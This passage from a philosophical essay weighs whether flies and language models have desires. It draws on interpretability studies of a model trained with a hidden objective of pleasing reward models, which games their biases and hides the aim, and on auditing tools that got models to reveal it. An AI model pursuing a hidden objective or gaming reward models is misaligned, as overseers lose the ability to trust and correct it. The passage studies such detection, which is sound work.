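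The most important difference is probably that a language model can take on many roles. It has learned from text by and about many kinds of people, and it can write a villain's plans without having such plans itself. In the model with the hidden objective, the bias features were active almost only on text in chat format, where the model writes as an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model had absorbed the biases into its assistant character. One of the more successful tools in *AuditBench* made models write the *user's* messages instead, and these sometimes revealed what the assistant was hiding.

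An artificial network may therefore have different goals in each role it plays, or no goals that belong to the network as a whole. A fly has one body to feed and doesn't switch between characters, so although its goals change with hunger and experience, they always belong to the same animal.

### Does either case justify talk of desires?

A sceptic can accept all these results and deny that any of them involves a desire. A simple program could pick a rhyme from a dictionary and then search for a sentence that ends with it. Changing the stored word would change the whole line, and the program would pass Hanna and Ameisen's test, but nobody would say it wanted to write about a rabbit. A sceptic could make the same objection about the fly's steering circuit.

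Chalmers partly avoids this objection by proposing "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat has a goal. Researchers can then attribute goals to a system without first settling whether it has a mind, and he reasonably argues that such descriptions can reveal reasons and patterns that a list of calculations would hide. But a "goal" entry in a thought log would then imply no more than a set point. Anyone worried about what an AI system is trying to do would want to know much more, such as whether it would find another way to the same result if someone blocked the first.

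Williams and colleagues say it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions. This matters in practice because people hope to read AI systems' internals to catch them lying or deceiving. On the usual philosophical definitions, lying requires a belief and deceiving requires an intention, so a detector would have to find the relevant belief or intention, not just a false sentence.

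The hidden objective is a stronger candidate for a desire than anything yet found in the fly. Lindsey and colleagues report that, as training went on, the model became more likely to act on new biases it had only just read about in its prompt. It seems to have combined a standing aim, pleasing reward models, with new information about how to do so. Combining the two is central to the usual criteria for desire, and no experiment has shown that FC2 activity does this. A sceptic could still reply that the model had learned the rule "do whatever reward models are said to like", or that it was playing a character who follows it.

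Researchers could adapt the devaluation test proposed for flies by giving the model a document saying that reward models no longer give higher scores for chocolate in recipes or for advice to call the emergency services. If the model is trying to get high scores from reward models, it should stop adding both. The circuits that Lindsey and colleagues traced suggest that it would mostly stop giving the advice but mostly keep adding the chocolate.
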